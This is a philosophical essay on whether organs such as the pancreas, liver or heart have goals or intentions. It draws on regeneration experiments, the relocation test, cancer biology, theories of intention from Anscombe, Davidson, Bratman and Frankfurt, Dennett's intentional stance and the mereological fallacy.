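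Worms probably didn't inherit a programme for surviving barium specifically, but they may have inherited a more general one. Cells that are overexcited for too long can adjust their channels, and barium could trigger that response even if no earlier worm had encountered it, just as people sweat the first time they sit in a sauna. Further experiments by Emmons-Bell and colleagues fit this idea. When they blocked calcium or chloride channels, heads survived their first exposure to barium, and when they blocked a different type of channel in adapted worms, the tolerance disappeared. If cells respond to overexcitement in this way, they don't have to search the whole genome, so the number of genes they might have tried doesn't show how ingenious they are.

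In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts whose cells were unusually large because they had extra sets of chromosomes. The wall of a newt's kidney tubule is normally eight to ten cells around in cross-section. Pezzulo and Levin report that fewer cells form the same tubule when the cells are larger, and that when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to leave a channel in the middle. The newt can therefore form the same structure by joining several cells or by folding one.

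This is good evidence of plasticity, and it also shows that "programme" and "goal" are not strict alternatives. A programme that checked the tube's width and continued or stopped building accordingly would be goal-directed by Nagel's standard. But none of the three experiments shows that the organ, rather than the animal, has the goal. The leg grew on a living frog, the head on a living worm, and the tubule inside a developing newt, so we could credit the outcome to either the part or the animal.

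### Moving things to a random place

Bourrat and Barron use a relocation test to argue that organs are not agents, and the test offers a way to decide whether the part or the whole is the agent. At every level from genes to colonies, they imagine moving the thing to a random place in its normal environment.

| What is moved | What would probably happen | Is it a candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
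| A human gene, within the nucleus | The cell would not copy it, because copying starts only at special sites on the DNA. | No |
| A retrotransposon (a stretch of DNA that carries instructions for the enzymes that copy it), within the cell | It could go on copying itself. | Yes |
| A cell, within the body | Many kinds would survive for a time and some would divide, though a long motor neuron would not. | Often |
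| A piece of tissue, within the body | It would usually die without a new blood supply, as a skin graft does. | Rarely |
| An organ, within the body | It would die unless somebody reconnected it. | Rarely |
| A whole organism, within its habitat | It would usually survive and reproduce for a time. | Usually |
| A colony of bees or ants, within its habitat | It would often do well, and beekeepers move hives routinely. | Often |

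Everything in the table depends on its surroundings to some extent. A cheetah needs prey and oxygen, but it can get them almost anywhere in its range. A kidney needs to be at a junction of an artery, a vein and a ureter. Bourrat and Barron infer that something that can survive only in a particular position within a larger system is part of that system, and that any goals are better ascribed to the whole.

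A surgeon usually places a donated kidney in the pelvis, well away from where kidneys grow, and it can work there for years. But the surgeon also connects its blood vessels and ureter, so the transplant is a weak counterexample to Bourrat and Barron, who have a random move in mind. Spleens provide a stronger one. When an injury ruptures someone's spleen, fragments may scatter through the abdomen, acquire a blood supply where they land, and survive for decades. This condition, called *splenosis*, is close to an accidental version of their thought experiment. Experimenters have also transplanted eyes to the tails of tadpoles. Pezzulo and Levin report that the tadpoles could use these eyes to learn, even though the eyes sent nerves to the spinal cord and had no direct connection to the brain.

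Bourrat and Barron accept that small grafts, and grafts in small animals, don't need to be reconnected as carefully. That accounts for the spleen and the tadpole, but it makes whether an organ counts as an agent depend on how oxygen reaches it. A large organ that isn't reconnected dies because oxygen can't spread through it fast enough before new vessels form. It would be strange if a fragment of spleen had a better claim to goals than a whole spleen just because it was small.

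Obligate parasites, which cannot live without a host, pose a different problem because the result depends on what counts as their normal environment. An adult tapeworm moved from one part of the intestine to another can reattach itself and go on feeding, but it would not live long in a muscle. It therefore passes if its normal environment is the intestine and probably fails if that environment is the whole person. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. Someone could then argue that a heart passes too, if its normal environment is defined as a chest with all the right vessels attached. Bourrat and Barron can reasonably object that this definition already specifies the heart's exact position. A tapeworm surrounded by digested food can do the rest for itself, but a moved heart needs someone to sew particular vessels to particular openings.

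Sterile worker insects are a problem for any test that requires reproduction. A worker that never lays an egg can still find food, avoid obstacles and carry the food home, and if any insect has goals, she does. Bourrat and Barron require reproduction only where it applies, which seems right, but their test then depends mostly on self-maintenance, which also has exceptions. A patient on a ventilator may be awake and determined to see her lawyer on Tuesday, although she would die within minutes if somebody moved her to a random part of the hospital. Bourrat and Barron could reply that the test applies to kinds of thing and that human beings in general pass it. Even so, her case shows that something can have goals without being able to keep itself alive.

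Bourrat and Barron leave artefacts aside, but a thermostat would fail their test because it cannot repair itself, even though it can regulate a room's temperature when wired to the heating. A kidney also regulates something and fails the test. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. Their test gives us good reason to deny that a kidney is trying to keep itself in existence, because it has so few means of doing so, but the test does not count against the kidney having the narrower goal of keeping blood flow steady.

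Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, exclude organs on different grounds. They hold that there is no life without agency, but that agency can come only from a whole, intact organism, which must be at least a functioning cell. They list the lifelong beating of the heart as an example of an animal's activity. On this view the beating is real activity, but the animal is the agent. It is hard to say whether this is a finding or just follows from their definition, since they start by defining agency as the autonomous activity of an organism.

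### Whether calling something an agent helps research

DiFrisco and Gawne reject attempts to find agency in all living things. They think natural selection already explains why organisms tend towards useful outcomes, and feedback mechanisms explain how they reach them. Human beings and perhaps some other animals also have psychological goals, which involve representing an outcome in advance. DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a notion of agency is needed to explain. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks suggesting that every living thing has some hidden self-awareness.

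In their example, someone says that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing it. This claim does not identify anything that an experimenter could measure or remove, and it does not explain why some wounds fail to heal. Clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells can explain both healing and failure to heal, because each stage can go wrong in its own way. Researchers who speak of a goal usually infer it from what the wound did, so the goal cannot then explain why the wound did it.

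Levin and Resnik would say that this ignores how the discoveries came about. They claim that researchers found the capacities of flatworms and frogs by applying ideas from behavioural science to tissues, not by reasoning up from genes and proteins. Even if they are right, an idea can lead to discoveries without being true of the thing it describes, as the example of "selfish" genes suggests. The success of this research is therefore much stronger evidence that the idea of tissues as agents is useful than that it is literally true. Levin and Resnik might deny that there is any difference, since they treat a claim about goals as a hypothesis about the best way to interact with a system.

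Some of DiFrisco and Gawne's criticisms do not apply to Levin and Resnik. These criticisms are aimed at people who say that mechanisms cannot explain agency, whereas Levin and Resnik say that every case of goal-directed activity has a physical mechanism. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that the bolder claims would need strong proof, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad.

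A more informative test would be whether an organ can learn. Levin and Resnik suggest that doctors might one day train tissues as Pavlov trained dogs, by giving an effective drug together with a neutral one until the neutral drug produces the effect on its own. In a whole animal, the brain might be responsible for such a result. If an isolated liver learned this way, it would have a capacity that no thermostat has, and DiFrisco and Gawne would have to account for an unexpected prediction. They could still look for the mechanism, as people do with learning in dogs.

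### Comparing a whole with its parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, asks whether a whole has *more* agency than its parts and proposes a way to measure the difference. He frames the question this way to avoid the argument about what is really an agent. Parts often can't all do at once what each would do alone. Cells, for example, compete for food and space. Watson calls this kind of unresolved conflict *frustration*. Parts that respond only to their immediate situation may get stuck, like a ball that rolls into a hollow halfway down a hill. A better organised system can go through a period of more frustration to reach a state with less, which Watson compares to delayed gratification.

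For example, suppose the cells of a tissue have settled into an arrangement with a total frustration of 10. A very different arrangement would reduce it to 4, but every small change raises it to at least 12, so without further organisation the cells stay where they are. If a new pattern of connections between the cells takes them past 12 and down to 4, the improvement of 6 measures what the organisation adds. Watson scores both arrangements by the original conflicts, so a system cannot improve its score by changing what counts as a conflict.

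He also explains how such an organisation could arise without a designer. In simulated networks, occasional shocks make the parts settle into many different arrangements over time. A simple rule strengthens the connections between parts that tend to settle together. Better arrangements tend to be easier to reach, so the network settles into them more often and the rule reinforces them. Eventually the network settles into good arrangements more reliably, including some it has never reached before.

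An organ could score well on this measure. Liver cells in a dish soon lose many of their specialised abilities, but they keep them for much longer in a liver. If we say that liver cells normally aim to survive and do their work, the organisation of the liver helps them achieve those goals. But the score depends on the goals we assign to the parts, as Watson admits. He thinks the choice is easier for cells, since our cells descend from cells that once lived alone. No organ has ancestors that lived alone, so we have a better idea of how much a liver adds to its cells than of how much a body adds to its liver.

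We can also learn little about ownership from the score. Loose liver cells and an organised liver both need blood from the rest of the body, and the liver's advantage disappears when the supply stops. Watson's scale starts very low, too. A rolling ball whose momentum carries it over a bump into a deeper hollow does slightly better than a ball without momentum, and he describes this as skating very close to no agency at all.

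### Cancer

Cancer is the part of the body that most seems to have goals of its own. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) traces how the simple goals of cells could have grown into the goals of whole bodies during evolution, and he interprets cancer as a reversal of that growth. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals through channels that connect them to their neighbours, and on his account this lets them work towards something as large as an organ. A cell that loses these connections returns to the goals of a single cell. It feeds and divides like an amoeba, and the rest of the body becomes its environment. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy cell, but the self it serves has shrunk to the cell alone.

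This reading suggests treating cancer by reconnecting the cells instead of killing them. Brook Chernet and Levin introduced cancer-causing genes into frog embryos and found that fewer tumours formed when they also changed the voltage across the membranes of cells, even cells some distance away. Levin and Resnik cite this work as a guide to future therapies. The experiment is evidence that the electrical state of tissue affects whether tumours form, but it is much weaker evidence that the cells' goals became larger, because voltage can influence cell division through ordinary chemical signals.

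Cancer is more usually explained as selection among lineages of cells, which acquire further mutations as they spread. This process can easily be mistaken for pursuit of a goal, as in drug resistance. A tumour shrinks during treatment and then grows back, and if the doctor changes the drug, it may grow back again by a different biochemical route. It may be that a few cells were already resistant, the drug killed the rest, and the survivors multiplied. No cell needs to have detected a setback or corrected for it, so a tumour can show both persistence and plasticity although nothing in it is regulating its size.

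The two explanations are compatible, since selection might favour cells that have lost their connections. They are likely to be useful at different stages of cancer. The tumours Chernet and Levin studied appeared quickly in young embryos, leaving little time for competition between lineages. In a person whose cancer has been evolving for ten years, the cells may differ so much that restoring their connections would affect only some of them.

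In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its parts work towards one overall goal. Most animals come close. The cells of a body descend from a single fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, and almost none of them can pass those genes on except by helping the body to reproduce. What is good for the animal is therefore usually good for the genes in each of its cells. A cancerous cell lineage is an exception because it multiplies at the animal's expense, though it normally dies when the animal does.

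By the same condition, the tumour is also a poor agent. Its lineages compete for oxygen and space, and a treatment that harms one may help another. If anything in a cancer has goals of its own, a cell or a single lineage is a better candidate than the tumour. Some lineages would pass Bourrat and Barron's test. One example is a tumour that dogs can pass to one another during mating. Its cells all descend from those of one dog that lived thousands of years ago, and the lineage is now a parasite that moves from host to host.

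A healthy organ is highly unified. The muscle cells of the heart contract together, and if they stop, the animal may die within minutes. But unity is necessary for agency, not sufficient. Hearts do not reproduce, and selection favours animals with good hearts over animals with bad ones, so the purpose that unites the heart's cells, in Okasha's evolutionary sense, belongs to the animal.

The placenta is only an apparent exception, because when it works against the mother's body, it does so for the fetus. It releases hormones that make the mother's tissues respond less to insulin, which leaves more glucose in her blood for the fetus, and her pancreas releases more insulin in return. The evolutionary biologist David Haig explains this as a conflict of interest between fetus and mother, since a fetus can gain by taking more than it benefits the mother to give. The placenta has no interests of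 its own in this conflict. It grows mainly from the embryo's cells, and the mother's body discards it after the birth.

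## What an intention requires, and whether an organ can meet it

A pancreas is an agent on the broadest accounts of agency, but that doesn't settle whether it *intends* to lower blood glucose. A woman with diabetes who injects insulin does intend this, although her injection and a healthy pancreas can lower glucose by about the same amount. If we can work out what makes her injection intentional, we can look for the same thing in the pancreas.

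Most recent work on intention starts from Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson or Michael Bratman. Holton says in *Anscombe II* that Davidson at first treated the intention with which a person acts as basic, while Bratman starts from the state of intending. Anscombe tries to show why the different forms of intention generally go together.

### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Because "reason for acting" is so close to the idea she wanted to explain, she began with cases where the question does not apply. A man sawing wood can reject the question "Why are you sawing one of Smith's planks?" by saying that he didn't know it was Smith's. His single act of sawing is intentional as sawing a plank but not as sawing Smith's plank.

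Anscombe's question also fails to apply when someone knows of a movement only by observing it. The example in Holton's notes is peristalsis, the squeezing that moves food along the gut. A man can find out that his gut is doing this, and a physiologist can tell him why, but the answer won't be his reason for doing anything. The question also fails to apply to some movements he knows of without observing them. When his leg jerks as he falls asleep, he can tell without looking that it moved, but not what caused it. The question does apply when his answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money he has in his pocket applies when the answer is "none".

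Critics question the phrase "without observation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on action points out that bodily sensations surely help people know how their limbs are moving, and that it is unclear why this shouldn't count as a kind of observation. But the woman with diabetes does not have to watch her hand to work out that she is trying to lower her glucose.

An organ's inability to answer questions doesn't rule out its having intentions, because Anscombe allowed that animals have them. We can ask why a cat is crouching and reply that it is stalking a bird. The "Why?" question matters because it brings out an order in what the agent does. Her main example is a man who moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which refills a house's supply with poisoned water, which poisons the people inside. If he wants them dead, each step is a means to the next. If he knows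 about the poison but is only doing his job, on her account he does not intentionally poison them. But she doubted that a man can settle what he intends just by saying what it is.

We can write a similar series for the pancreas, from releasing insulin to protecting the eyes, but these are only effects in the order they happen. In the man's case, there is a fact about how far along the series his intention goes, and it depends on him. Nothing in the pancreas seems to determine how far along its series an intention would go.

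### Davidson: a desire and a belief that cause the action

Davidson's account requires a particular kind of cause. As Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets it out, an action is intentional under a description only if a *primary reason* of the agent's caused it. A primary reason has two parts:

- a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property;
- a belief that this action, under that description, has the property.

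Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do so. In Davidson's terms, he has a favourable attitude towards actions that light the room and believes that flipping the switch is one of them. The light also alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, alerting the burglar and flipping the switch are the same action, but the man did not alert the burglar intentionally, because he had no belief that connected doing so with anything he wanted. Davidson's "favourable attitudes" include urges, moral views and social conventions as well as ordinary desires.

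Davidson offered these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because a desire and a belief can cause a movement in the wrong way. In his best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, and most of them think the missing condition is the climber's control over his hands.

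### Bratman: a commitment that settles the matter

A woman who turns down a Friday lunch because she intends to see the dentist that day has not yet gone, and she may not much want to go. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats an intention like hers as a state distinct from both acting and wanting. It is a commitment that settles what she will do unless she has reason to reconsider. Once she has formed it, she stops weighing whether to go and starts working out how to get there.

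Desires don't have to fit together in this way. She can want to be at the dentist's and at the restaurant at noon, but she can't sensibly intend both while believing that she can't do both. Bratman used this difference to show that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do exactly that. He imagined a person who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that she can't hit both targets. She tries for both anyway, to improve her chances of hitting one, and hits one through skill. She hits it intentionally. But if she had intended to hit it, she would by the same reasoning have intended to hit the other, and she couldn't sensibly intend both while knowing that she couldn't hit both.

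An organ could therefore fall short of Bratman's account and still do something intentionally, so it is fairer to test it against conditions from all three philosophers, together with the control that the climber lacked:

- **Reason:** it wants some outcome, and acts as it does because it takes this to be a way of getting it.
- **Knowledge:** it knows what it is doing, under the relevant description, and not just by watching itself.
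- **Commitment:** its aim settles what it will do, leads it to look for means, and rules out incompatible aims.
- **Control:** it guides the movement itself.

Not everyone would require all of these. Davidson came to think only creatures with language have beliefs, which would rule out cats. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) argues for a category wide enough to include them. In her example, a hungry cat stalks a pigeon, sees a large dog coming, gives up, and lies in the sun watching to see whether the dog leaves. The cat may not think of the dog as a *reason* to retreat, but its desire for the pigeon and its information about the dog together affect what it does. If the pancreas did even this much, there would be a reasonable case that it has intentions.

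### Checking the pancreas

When glucose rises, more of it enters the pancreatic cells that make insulin. As the cells break it down, channels in their membranes close, the voltage across the membranes changes, calcium flows in, and the cells release insulin. Sulphonylureas, a group of drugs for diabetes, close the same channels directly, and they can make the pancreas go on releasing insulin when glucose is already dangerously low. This counts against calling the closing of the channels a belief that glucose is high.

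The drug alone doesn't show that the pancreas has no beliefs, because people also have false beliefs. We also have to look at how it responds to other evidence. Suppose the woman's meter wrongly gives a high reading while she is sweating and shaking, which are signs of low glucose. She can suspect the meter, wash her hands, test again and put the syringe away. O'Brien holds that an intentional agent must be able to revise its information rationally when it gets new information. The pancreas also receives signals from nerves and gut hormones that increase or decrease its output, but as far as anyone knows, it cannot use one signal to work out that another is wrong.

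The other half of a reason is a desire, which represents a way things could be and moves the agent to bring it about. In an example of Anscombe's, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's, the mistake is in the detective's record. A desire is like the shopping list. A pancreas may contain something like the detective's record, since the state of its channels varies with glucose, but it can help to steady glucose without containing anything like the shopping list. When we say that a pancreas that releases too much insulin has gone wrong, we are judging it by its function, which is not a standard the pancreas itself uses.

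The pancreas shows even less sign of knowledge. The woman knows that she is lowering her glucose as well as pushing a plunger, and she would stop if she learned that the syringe held water. If a person's tissues stop responding to insulin, her pancreas releases more because glucose is high, not because it has noticed that insulin isn't working.

The pancreas does not show commitment either, although it appears to prepare for meals. It starts to release insulin when a person tastes food, before any glucose from the meal has reached the blood. But this early release depends on nerve signals from the brain, and responding early to a trigger does not amount to planning. Intentions also need to be consistent with one another, while the tendencies of the pancreas do not. After a meal of protein with little carbohydrate, it releases insulin and glucagon together, although they have opposite effects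 on glucose. This is useful because the glucagon keeps the insulin from driving glucose too low. It would be a mistake for a person to intend both to raise her glucose and to lower it, but there is no mistake in the pancreas having both tendencies, and the result depends on their relative strength.

### Who guides the movement?

On the condition of control, Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action* moved attention from what happens before a movement to what happens during it. Frankfurt calls behaviour *purposive* when some independent mechanism is ready to correct for anything that would throw it off course. Di Nucci explains that Frankfurt then distinguishes purposive movements guided by the agent from those guided by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. A man's pupils widen when the lights go down, which helps him see, and they adjust again if the light changes.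 This movement is of the second kind, because a mechanism in the man guides it, rather than the man himself.

Frankfurt's distinction lets us accept everything that biologists report about regulation in organs without ascribing intentions to the organs. A difficulty is that he said little about what makes a mechanism the agent's own. He thought that a spider guides its legs, so on his view an agent needn't be able to reflect. We can at least distinguish a spider's walking, in which all its legs move in ways that help it get somewhere, from a twitch in one leg. A similar contrast is hard to draw for a pancreas. Its cells release insulin by the mechanism just described, and nothing further seems to count as the pancreas guiding the release, or failing to.

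*Agentially Controlled Action* discusses the more recent work of the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks we can attribute control to the whole individual when it comes from the executive system, the part of the mind that directs attention and coordinates the other subsystems. The cells of the pancreas do influence one another, but coordinating the release of a few hormones is very different from choosing which of many possible activities the whole animal will pursue.

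### Breathing

Breathing is a good test of Frankfurt's distinction because a mechanism and a person can guide the same muscles. In automatic breathing, according to *Agentially Controlled Action*, sensors in the brainstem and in arteries of the neck and chest respond to gases in the blood, chiefly carbon dioxide, and signal a network in the lower brainstem. This network adjusts the depth and rhythm of each breath through the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. A man climbing stairs breathes harder without thinking about it. His breathing is flexible and goal-directed, and the brainstem and spinal cord can produce it alone.

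He can also breathe deliberately, to show impatience, to pause for effect in a speech, or to calm himself. Deliberate breathing uses largely the same muscles, and when he is trying to catch his breath, the goal and the signals from the sensors are also the same. But the commands also come from the motor cortex, a region involved in voluntary movement. Some strokes cut the pathway from the cortex and leave the automatic system working, so the patient keeps breathing but cannot take a deep breath when a doctor asks.

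Suppose a swimmer bets a friend that she can cross a pool underwater. She holds her breath because she wants to win, she knows that she is holding it, and she has settled on reaching the far side. Holding it meets all of the conditions drawn from Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman. As carbon dioxide builds up, the automatic system's drive to breathe grows stronger. Only the swimmer has a bet, a plan and a reason for holding out, even though we might say that her brainstem wants her to breathe. If she finally gasps against her will, the gasp serves the goal of getting oxygen, but she does not do it on purpose.

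### Is it enough that she could step in?

Philosophers disagree about the ordinary breaths she takes before the swim. She pays them no attention, but she could change any of them if she wanted to. Frankfurt held that an agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. He imagined a driver who lets his car coast downhill, is happy with its speed and direction, and never touches the controls. On his view, the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. Helen Steward and Yair Levy, among others, have developed related views on which the power to stop or change a movement makes it the agent's own.

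*Agentially Controlled Action* objects that on such views every breath is an action. The swimmer can take over her breathing when it goes wrong, just as the driver can brake, so she should count as acting whenever she breathes, perhaps even in her sleep. If she nearly drowned and briefly lost the power to change her breathing, her breaths would stop being actions until she regained it. Yet both sides usually cite automatic breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action.

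Di Nucci and Levy have each replied to such cases that the control is too limited. Di Nucci notes that we can put off blinking or breathing only for a while. That limit doesn't seem to separate actions from other behavior, though, because nobody can hold an arm up indefinitely either, and raising an arm is an action. Not all the cases have such a limit, either. Some patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long periods, and a determined person could presumably control his posture all day, but it doesn't follow that ordinary swallowing and slouching are actions.

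*Agentially Controlled Action* argues instead that agents control a movement only when they actually influence it as it unfolds, often by small acts of attention and choice. On this view the coasting driver does influence the car's movement, because he is watching the road and repeatedly deciding to leave the controls alone. If he closed his eyes, or let his mind wander to an argument at work, he would no longer be in control. The claim about closed eyes is convincing, but the claim about the wandering mind is less so, because many people have driven home while thinking about something else, and it would be strange to say that they weren't driving.

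Di Nucci has a deeper reason for resisting such a view. If control is something we do, then defining action as movement under our control explains action by means of more action. The small choices that are supposed to guide a movement are open to this objection, because the philosopher Chandra Sripada, whose work the alternative partly relies on, describes acts of self-control as made up of tiny mental *actions*. A defender could reply that attention and choice are simpler than whole actions and need a separate explanation, but someone would then have to supply that explanation.

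I think the breathing case shows that the ability to intervene is not enough, even if nobody has yet said exactly what else is needed. The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary breath belongs to the swimmer or is only a product of her body, but neither says that her brainstem intends it, so the dispute matters less for the question about organs. Insulin is a simpler case. She can make her pancreas release more of it by eating a biscuit, but she can't directly speed up or stop the release, so it is an effect of her action, just as light is an effect of flipping a switch.

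### The intentional stance

All this assumes that some fact about the inside of a pancreas, or of a person, settles whether it has beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett doubts this. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two views of what it is to ask whether someone has a particular belief. On one, it is like asking whether he has a particular virus, which is an objective matter about what is inside him. On the other, it is like asking whether he has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what we're interested in. Dennett accepts part of each view. He thinks that there are real patterns in behaviour, but that we can see them only by adopting the intentional stance.

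He imagines a contest between a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle and an ordinary person who overhears a telephone call. A woman's husband tells her that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and the eavesdropper's success will seem miraculous to him. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that such patterns persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. The husband may take a different road or find the first shop closed, but he'll probably still arrive with the wine.

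This is the best argument for beliefs and desires in organs, because it doesn't require us to find anything like a thought inside them. We can say, for example, that the liver wants to keep the brain supplied with glucose, believes that no food is coming, and so releases what it has stored. This correctly predicts that it will release glucose overnight. When the store runs low, the liver makes new glucose from other materials, including the building blocks of protein. Someone who knew no biochemistry could have guessed something like this from the supposed desire. If successful prediction is all there is to having beliefs and desires, it isn't obvious why we should exclude the liver.

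### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, who placed himself in Dennett's camp, thought that Dennett had made it too easy for something to count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closes a switch because it wants the room at a certain temperature and perceives that the room is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. His preferred answer is that an explanation in terms of wants is legitimate when it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common, which he calls the *unity condition*. He prefers this to two other possible replies, that we often don't know the chemistry and that we can look at things however we like. The second of these would allow Dennett's explanation of the thermostat.

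He illustrates it with an imaginary sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but saying that it wants food adds nothing, because one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement already cover every case. Another animal might dig, chase, wait or climb, depending on the situation. These situations may look, smell and sound quite different, but in each of them the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. The idea of getting food unites these cases in a way that no single mechanism could, and it lets us predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

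The animal can make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore says that each situation must be relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to situations in which it really could get food. He also uses the condition to decide *what* an animal wants. Suppose a monkey gives a leopard call, and its companions climb a tree. To show that the monkey wanted them to believe there was a leopard, and not merely to climb, we would need other occasions on which the call was suited to giving them that information but not to making them climb.

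The liver does better on this test than the sea creature, since it has two ways of supplying glucose. But low insulin and high glucagon promote both, so a short description of the hormones explains most of what the supposed desire was meant to explain. The two routes also share their last step, in which one enzyme converts the product into free glucose. Some children are born without a working version of this enzyme. Between meals, the glucose in their blood falls dangerously low while their livers fill with stored sugar they cannot release. The liver has no third method, but the parents can feed the children at short intervals or give them uncooked cornstarch, which releases glucose slowly, and if a child won't take it, they find some other way. It is therefore useful to predict that the parents will get glucose into the child somehow, but the same prediction about the liver is a poor one.

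### What Dennett can reply

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied to Bennett. He accepted the example of the food-seeking animal but denied that it marks a boundary between real wants and a mere way of speaking. He argued that one theorist may see a unifying concept where another sees shorthand for a long list of simple reflexes. Nobody tracks what is appropriate perfectly, and Dennett saw the difference between engineers who try only their usual solution and more inventive ones as a matter of degree. He also thought that his own rules already served Bennett's purpose, because they require us to assume that a system is rational and to ascribe no more to it than its behaviour supports.

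He could say the same about the parents and the liver, since the parents would eventually run out of ideas and their ingenuity must also depend on mechanisms. I think he is right that the unity condition gives no sharp boundary. Bennett had already accepted that it is a matter of degree, but added that some things can still have too little unity to qualify. If we can list all of a system's reflexes in a few lines, and nothing new happens when we block them, it is hard to see what we add by saying that it wants something. That description is justified when we can't write such a list and the system keeps reaching the same end in unexpected ways. An organ might turn out to be like that, but on present evidence the liver and pancreas aren't.

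Even if the liver had beliefs and desires, these would not amount to intentions. By Dennett's standard, if the liver intends to supply glucose, we should be able to predict something that we couldn't predict from its desire alone. From the swimmer's intention, we can predict that she will stop reconsidering once she is underwater, and that she won't agree to meet someone in the changing room at the same moment. It is hard to think of a comparable prediction about a liver.

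Levin and Resnik, who go further than almost anyone in ascribing goals to tissues, do not claim that organs act intentionally. They count only the most advanced ways of promoting a goal as intentional action, which they describe as conscious and deliberate. They also allow that causal roles may best explain some simple regulation, such as homeostasis, without appealing to agency or intelligence. Such regulation would include much of what the pancreas does.

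## Can psychological words apply to a part of a person at all?

Checking a pancreas for beliefs and plans assumes that it could in principle have them. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett (not Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition) and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny this. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argued that words such as "think", "want" and "decide" apply to whole animals, and that applying them to a part of an animal makes no sense. They called this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They were mainly concerned with claims about the brain, and Hacker, in *Does your brain actually think?*, includes intending among the attributes that people wrongly give it. If a brain can't intend anything, a stomach presumably can't either.

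A senseless claim is different from a false one. *Situated Psychopathology* gives the examples of a brain, which cannot see but is not therefore blind, and a sandwich, which is neither awake nor asleep. If "the stomach wants food" were merely false, we could test it by experiment, but if it is senseless, no experiment could show it to be true, because nobody has said what to look for.

### The argument in steps

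Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, reconstructs the argument as it applies to the brain. With the stomach added, it goes roughly like this:

1. It makes sense to apply a psychological word to something only if that thing could meet the criteria for the word, meaning the evidence that the word's meaning ties to it.
2. The criteria for psychological words consist of human behaviour, or behaviour that resembles it.
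3. So it makes sense to apply these words only to things that can behave in such ways.
4. Brains and stomachs cannot behave in such ways.
5. So it makes no sense to say that a brain or a stomach thinks, wants or intends.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject the first, second or fourth step.

The first two steps depend on a difference between two kinds of evidence. Researchers may discover that a certain pattern on a brain scan goes with pain, but to do so they must already be able to tell who is in pain from what people say and do. The scan is evidence of pain because researchers discovered this link, whereas groaning and limping are part of how anyone learns what "pain" means.

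John Searle objected that this confuses the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker agree that the two differ, and that people can be in pain without showing it. But they hold that attributing a mental state to something makes sense only if it also makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in a way that *would* show the state.

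*Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* challenges the second step more forcefully. It argues that evidence from behaviour and evidence from the brain can each sometimes overrule the other. A 2006 case in which a brain scan overruled behaviour seems to support this. Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a woman who had been unresponsive since a car crash and had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity was like that of healthy volunteers, and they concluded that she was following the instruction. Bennett and Hacker could accept this result, because a woman is the kind of being that can act on instructions, and she was the one who imagined playing tennis. The case therefore weakens the claim that behaviour is always decisive, but it doesn't support ascribing the imagining to her cortex.

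For the fourth step, Bennett and Hacker point to how animals act when they perceive things. An animal moves closer to see better, looks under hedges, and runs from a predator it has seen. The animal does these things, not its brain, although the brain makes them possible.

### A leg can hurt

Bennett and Hacker accept that some psychological words literally apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Glock infers that the objection can't be about parts and wholes, because no general rule stops psychological words that apply to an animal from applying to its parts. His other reason is that Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers think, although a computer isn't part of an animal. Glock thinks "category mistake" is a better name for the error, which means applying a word to something that isn't even a candidate for it.

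The concession does little to show that a stomach can want or decide things. Someone who says "my stomach hurts" is saying where a pain is, but wanting and deciding have no place in the body in that sense. A woman asked where she decided to get married might say "on a train", but Bennett and Hacker point out that the answer is never "in the prefrontal lobes".

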